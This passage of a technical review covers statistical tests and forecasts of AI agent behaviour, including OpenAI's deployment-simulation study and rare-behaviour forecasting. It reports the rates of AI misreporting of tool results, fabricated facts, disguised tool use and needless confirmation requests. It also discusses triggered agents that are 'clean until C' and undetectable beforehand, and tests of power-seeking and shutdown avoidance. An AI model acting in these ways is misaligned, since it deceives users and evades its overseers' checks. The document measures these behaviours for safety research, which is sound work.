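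Testing success-or-failure records as they arrive is harder. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing exchangeability* that a bettor who sees each result directly can never make money if no bet may have a positive expected profit under any exchangeable distribution. This rule covers every constant success rate. A bet that gains from a success breaks it when the rate is close to 1, and a bet that gains from a failure breaks it when the rate is close to 0, so the only permitted bets never gain.

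Vovk's conformal bettor avoids this result by betting on only the randomised p-values, which hide part of the record. Ramdas and colleagues divide the probability of the record under a mixture of Markov chains by the highest probability that any constant success rate gives it. This ratio never exceeds the wealth of a fair bettor against the true rate, so rejecting a constant rate when the ratio reaches 20 is valid at the 5% level, even though the ratio is not the wealth of a single fair bettor. For ten successes followed by ten failures, the ratio is about 900.

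Such tests take longer when the memory is weaker. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021), in *Conformal testing*, simulated sequences in which each result repeated the previous one with probability 0.6 or 0.9. A bettor who knew the probability would need about 150 results to turn $1 into $20 when it was 0.6, and eight or nine when it was 0.9. The conformal bettor they designed did nearly as well, but it also had to know the probability in advance. For the refund agent whose notes lower its success rate from 0.9 to 0.6 after a failure, even a bettor who knew both rates would need about 85 episodes.

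### Changes that no test can detect

Some departures from exchangeability leave too little evidence for a test to detect them reliably. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a sequence of coin tosses in which only the first coin has a different bias. One toss isn't enough to reveal the difference, and the later tosses contain no information about the first coin's bias. Similarly, an agent's first episode after installation might follow a different distribution from all the others, and no test could reliably detect it.

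Until condition C arises, an agent that is "clean until C" can't be told apart from one that never fails. If a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for the agent that never fails, it also has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm for the other agent before C, whatever score or bet it uses. If the harmful act is deleting the customer database, the earliest evidence in these records will be the deletion itself.

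## Forecasts compared with what AI systems later did

Tests of exchangeability check an assumption behind a forecast. An observer can also check the forecast itself by writing it down before the outcome is known and scoring it afterwards. The forecast has to be written first because someone who has seen the outcome can easily justify choices of data and method that happen to fit it.

### Scores, calibration and baselines

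The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

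The refund agent retried in 40% of its past episodes, but a forecaster who separated the two kinds of task gave a retry a probability of 0.08 in routine refunds and 0.88 in disputes. Suppose that the next 100 episodes contain 60 refunds, 6 of them with a retry, and 40 disputes, 34 of them with a retry:

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 for every episode | 0.240 | 0.673 |
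| 0.08 for refunds, 0.88 for disputes | 0.106 | 0.367 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 40% of the episodes contained a retry. The second is slightly miscalibrated, with observed rates of 10% and 85%, but has much better scores. Calibration measures how closely the stated probabilities match observed rates, so a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing one episode from another.

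The logarithmic score is more useful than the Brier score for rare acts. If an act occurs in one episode in 1,000 and a forecaster predicts one in 100,000, the error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.1% but the expected logarithmic score by 46%.

A forecast's score means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the behaviour's previous rate, which assumes next month will be like last month. It takes no effort to compute and is hard to beat when behaviour changes slowly.

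### What a split tests

How the observer divides the record determines what a good score is evidence for. If episodes go at random into a part for fitting and a part for testing, as in TraceToChain's held-out test, success shows only that the method can forecast more episodes of the same sort. Three stricter splits test different claims:

- Leaving out whole tasks tests whether behaviour on familiar tasks is a guide to behaviour on new ones.
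- Leaving out whole models tests whether the records of some agents are informative about another.
- Fitting on episodes before a certain date and testing on later ones tests whether the future resembles the past. A random split can't test this, because it puts episodes from every month in both parts.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports the largest published comparison of forecasts with later behaviour. OpenAI's researchers took earlier ChatGPT conversations with a previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The researchers used the share of replies showing each behaviour as the forecast of its rate after release. The study used about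 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026.

The method treats past and future conversations as exchangeable up to the point where the model replies, but the model changes. In the earlier formula for a trajectory, this means keeping the histories and replacing the policy.

OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. It describes the errors in the tail as "roughly 10x larger". The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold.

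The forecasts also got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate of a type of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, changed by at least 1.5-fold. The one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which the simulation predicted would fall but which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. With 13 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 64%. OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. Across all kinds of behaviour, including misaligned actions such as lying about tools, the simulation was right for 84% of the large changes. When small changes are included, it was right in 20 of 27 disallowed-content cases, compared with 16 for the usual tests.

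The results for the exact rates are mixed. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
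| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation was closer than the previous rate in the first three rows, but in the last three it was further away and predicted the wrong direction of change. Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, the simulation had the better logarithmic score in 11, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The main planned test therefore gives no evidence that the simulation beats assuming no change.

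The simulation's forecast was more accurate than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so a developer can't use the simulation only for those behaviours.

The study also illustrates why forecasts should be registered before anyone sees the outcomes. The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. They then found two mistakes in the baselines. Correcting these raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66 for the comparison with the previous rate, and from 0.006 to 0.047 for the comparison with OpenAI's usual tests. The simulation still beat those tests on 6 of 9 behaviours, but the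 researchers no longer call the result confirmatory.

### Where the errors came from

To test whether the symmetry assumption caused the errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Both the model and the conversations were the right ones, so any remaining error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error from using older conversations would have been about 2.5-fold.

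The past still resembles the future only approximately. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within a release than between consecutive releases. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users' behaviour may explain only part of the weekly variation.

When only one reply is replayed, the earlier part of the conversation still contains the old model's replies, and the new model might have taken the conversation somewhere else. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

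### Agents with simulated tools

Forecasting is harder for an agent because each action changes what happens next. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second language model simulate the results of tool calls. They tested this with GPT-5.5 as the new model, on about 120,000 coding trajectories from the company's staff that were originally produced with GPT-5.4.

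A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same trajectory and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it stood at that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the third model couldn't tell the two continuations apart.

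Checking whether a simulated continuation looks real is a weaker test than comparing rates, because a realistic continuation can still be unlikely. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's trajectories with GPT-5.4, the rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched the real ones. This supports the simulator but doesn't test a forecast for a new agent. The simulation predicted more misaligned behaviour for GPT-5.5 in most categories, but the study did not check that forecast against later use.

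### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 behaviours in the replays with the rates in real use.

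The forecasts were surprisingly accurate for data that old. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models separately for each behaviour, and the forecast and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. In the main study, which used three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations.

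Forecasts for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, had raw errors about 37 times larger than forecasts for the other behaviours. Since nearly all forecasts were within a factor of 11, a few extreme misses probably account for most of that gap. WildChat consists mainly of short chats, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user. An observer of the refund agent would have a similar problem if they only had records of customers asking questions.

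### Rare behaviours from small samples

Simple counting gives a forecast near zero for a behaviour that never appears in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be one in a million for a prompt that always seems harmless. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the sample.

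If p is this probability, they define a score for the prompt and assume a straight line for the highest scores:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),\qquad \log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Here S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, and a and b come from the ten highest scores in the sample. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and one in 1,000 reaches 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts is 10<sup>−2.67</sup>, or 0.2%, and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is 10<sup>−1.78</sup>, or 1.7%.

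The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasting the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. Their baseline assumed that all the scores follow a bell curve. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by much more. With a sample of 900 prompts and a target of 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

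Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no sampled instruction had made the misaligned answer the likelier one, the errors were 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. Choosing an answer is also very different from carrying out a plan over many steps.

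In all these tests, the sample and the later prompts came from the same source, so the tests cover an increase in scale but not a change in users, tasks or models.

A later test was less favourable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real WildChat prompts that the collection marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

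They give two ways this can happen: the highest scores may not follow a straight line, or the sample may lack a rare kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. If a model's reactions to common prompts are little help in predicting its reactions to these attacks, this is the "clean until C" problem again, and a better forecasting method can't solve it.

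Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, lighter retraining that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The approach requires the ability to retrain the model, and its worst-case forecasts apply to the retrained model.

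Measuring tiny probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed per prompt by using importance sampling, which makes harmful answers more common during the test and then corrects for this. With 1,000 samples per prompt, its estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. However, the method can't add kinds of prompt that are missing from the test set.

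### Success or failure before the end

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, forecast a single episode while it is still running. Their system, Precog-RM, converts every action and every result into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines these into one point for the whole trajectory. The researchers trained the network on many tasks so that successes at the same task lie close together, away from the failures. For a new task, the system needs a few finished episodes of each kind. It then measures the distances d<sub>s</sub> and d<sub>f</sub> from the current episode to the average success and the average failure:

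$$P(\text{success})=\frac{e^{-d_s}}{e^{-d_s}+e^{-d_f}}$$

With distances of 1 and 3, for example, the forecast is 0.88.

The researchers tested Precog-RM on customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, with three models and 50 episodes per task. They kept only tasks at which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and held out a third of the tasks. The baselines were simpler classifiers fitted separately to each new task. They again used AUROC, here to measure how well each method distinguished successes from failures at the same task. With about 33 labelled episodes per task, Precog-RM scored between 0.78 and 0.95 and beat every baseline in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Its advantage was larger when labels were scarce. With two successes and two failures, it did as well as the best baseline with eight of each.

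The system also transferred to new models. Its AUROC for a model absent from training averaged 0.80 after training on one other model and 0.84 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 when the training data included the model. On new benchmarks, it did no better than an untrained network. An observer could therefore hope to reuse such a system when the shop's agent switches to a new model, but not when the agent is given a different job.

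Forecasts made partway through an episode were useful but too confident. Gill and colleagues had the system commit to a forecast once its estimated probability of success or failure passed 90%. In customer service, it committed before the end in 45% of episodes and was right in 84% of those. A calibrated forecaster would have been right at least 90% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, the system was right 74% of the time. The forecasts may have been too confident because the formula ignores how often the agent succeeds at the task overall. In medical diagnosis, the early forecasts were close to chance, probably because the models could often reach the diagnosis from what they already knew, whatever happened in the conversation.

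The order of the steps mattered little for these forecasts. In a design study on the customer-service tasks, the network scored 0.91 without information about order and 0.81 with it, and shuffling the steps hardly changed the lower score. Function calling was an exception. For GPT-5-mini, a simple classifier improved from 0.91 to 0.95 when it could use pairs of successive steps.

Levy and colleagues make a related forecast for models that reason at length before giving a single answer. Their trained forecasters use one recorded run to predict how likely the model is to give the same answer again, and how much removing part of the question would change it. The researchers compared these predictions with ten new runs per question. The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning as ordinary text. This suggests that a record can contain information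 about future behaviour that a reader would miss.

### Forecasting the actions themselves

None of these methods forecasts a sequence of actions. Deployment simulation and Jones and colleagues' method predict rates or probabilities of particular behaviours, Precog-RM predicts success or failure, and Levy and colleagues' forecasters predict answers.

A forecast of a sequence would be easy to score, because the logarithmic score of a whole trajectory is the sum of the scores of its steps. The refund agent's chain gave the steps of its second episode probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.25, so the score is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.69 + 1.39 = 4.38.

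Fujikawa and colleagues come closest to this. Their Agent Behavior Maps compare 100 open-weight models without running each one to build the map. They recorded 500 household-task trajectories from two models, with 10,388 steps in all, and calculated how probable each of the 100 models found every recorded action. Two models are close on the map if they find the same actions likely in the same situations. If d<sub>t</sub> is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities at step t, the squared distance is the variance of d<sub>t</sub> over all M steps, and half of this times the mean trajectory length T̄ estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two agents:

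$$D^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_t (d_t-\bar d)^2,\qquad \text{estimated divergence}=\frac{\bar T}{2}\,D^2$$

This divergence is also how much the logarithmic score would worsen on average if an observer forecast one agent's trajectories using the other agent's policy instead of its own. To check the estimates, the researchers ran eight models on 988 tasks and had every model score every trajectory. The estimates ranked the 28 pairs of models almost correctly (rank correlation 0.95) but were typically 7.5 times too high. The map can therefore show which of two agents is the better stand-in for a third, but not how good the forecast would be.

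The researchers also tested the map by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its success rate from the models nearest to it. For new household tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from the model's size. The map's advantage shrank or disappeared on tasks unlike those used to build it. For web-page tasks, predictions from size did better, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.56 for the best prediction from the map alone.

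Neighbours on the map also acted alike. On the household tasks, a model's action sequences were 0.88 standard deviations closer to those of its five nearest neighbours than to those of other models. The difference was 0.40 for the five models closest in size and 0.65 for the five closest in success rate, so the map contains information about behaviour that success rates don't. In the other environments, neighbours on the map were mostly about as similar as models with matching success rates.

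The same approach partly predicts what happens when the harness changes. On τ-bench, the researchers measured how a model's position on the map changed when they added one component to its harness, such as a planning step or a search through older history. Adding the changes from two components predicted their combined effect quite well, with a median cosine of 0.90 between the predicted and actual directions, where 1 is a perfect match. On the household tasks, the median cosine was only 0.63. The history search combined well with the other components, but planning and written reasoning together moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects.
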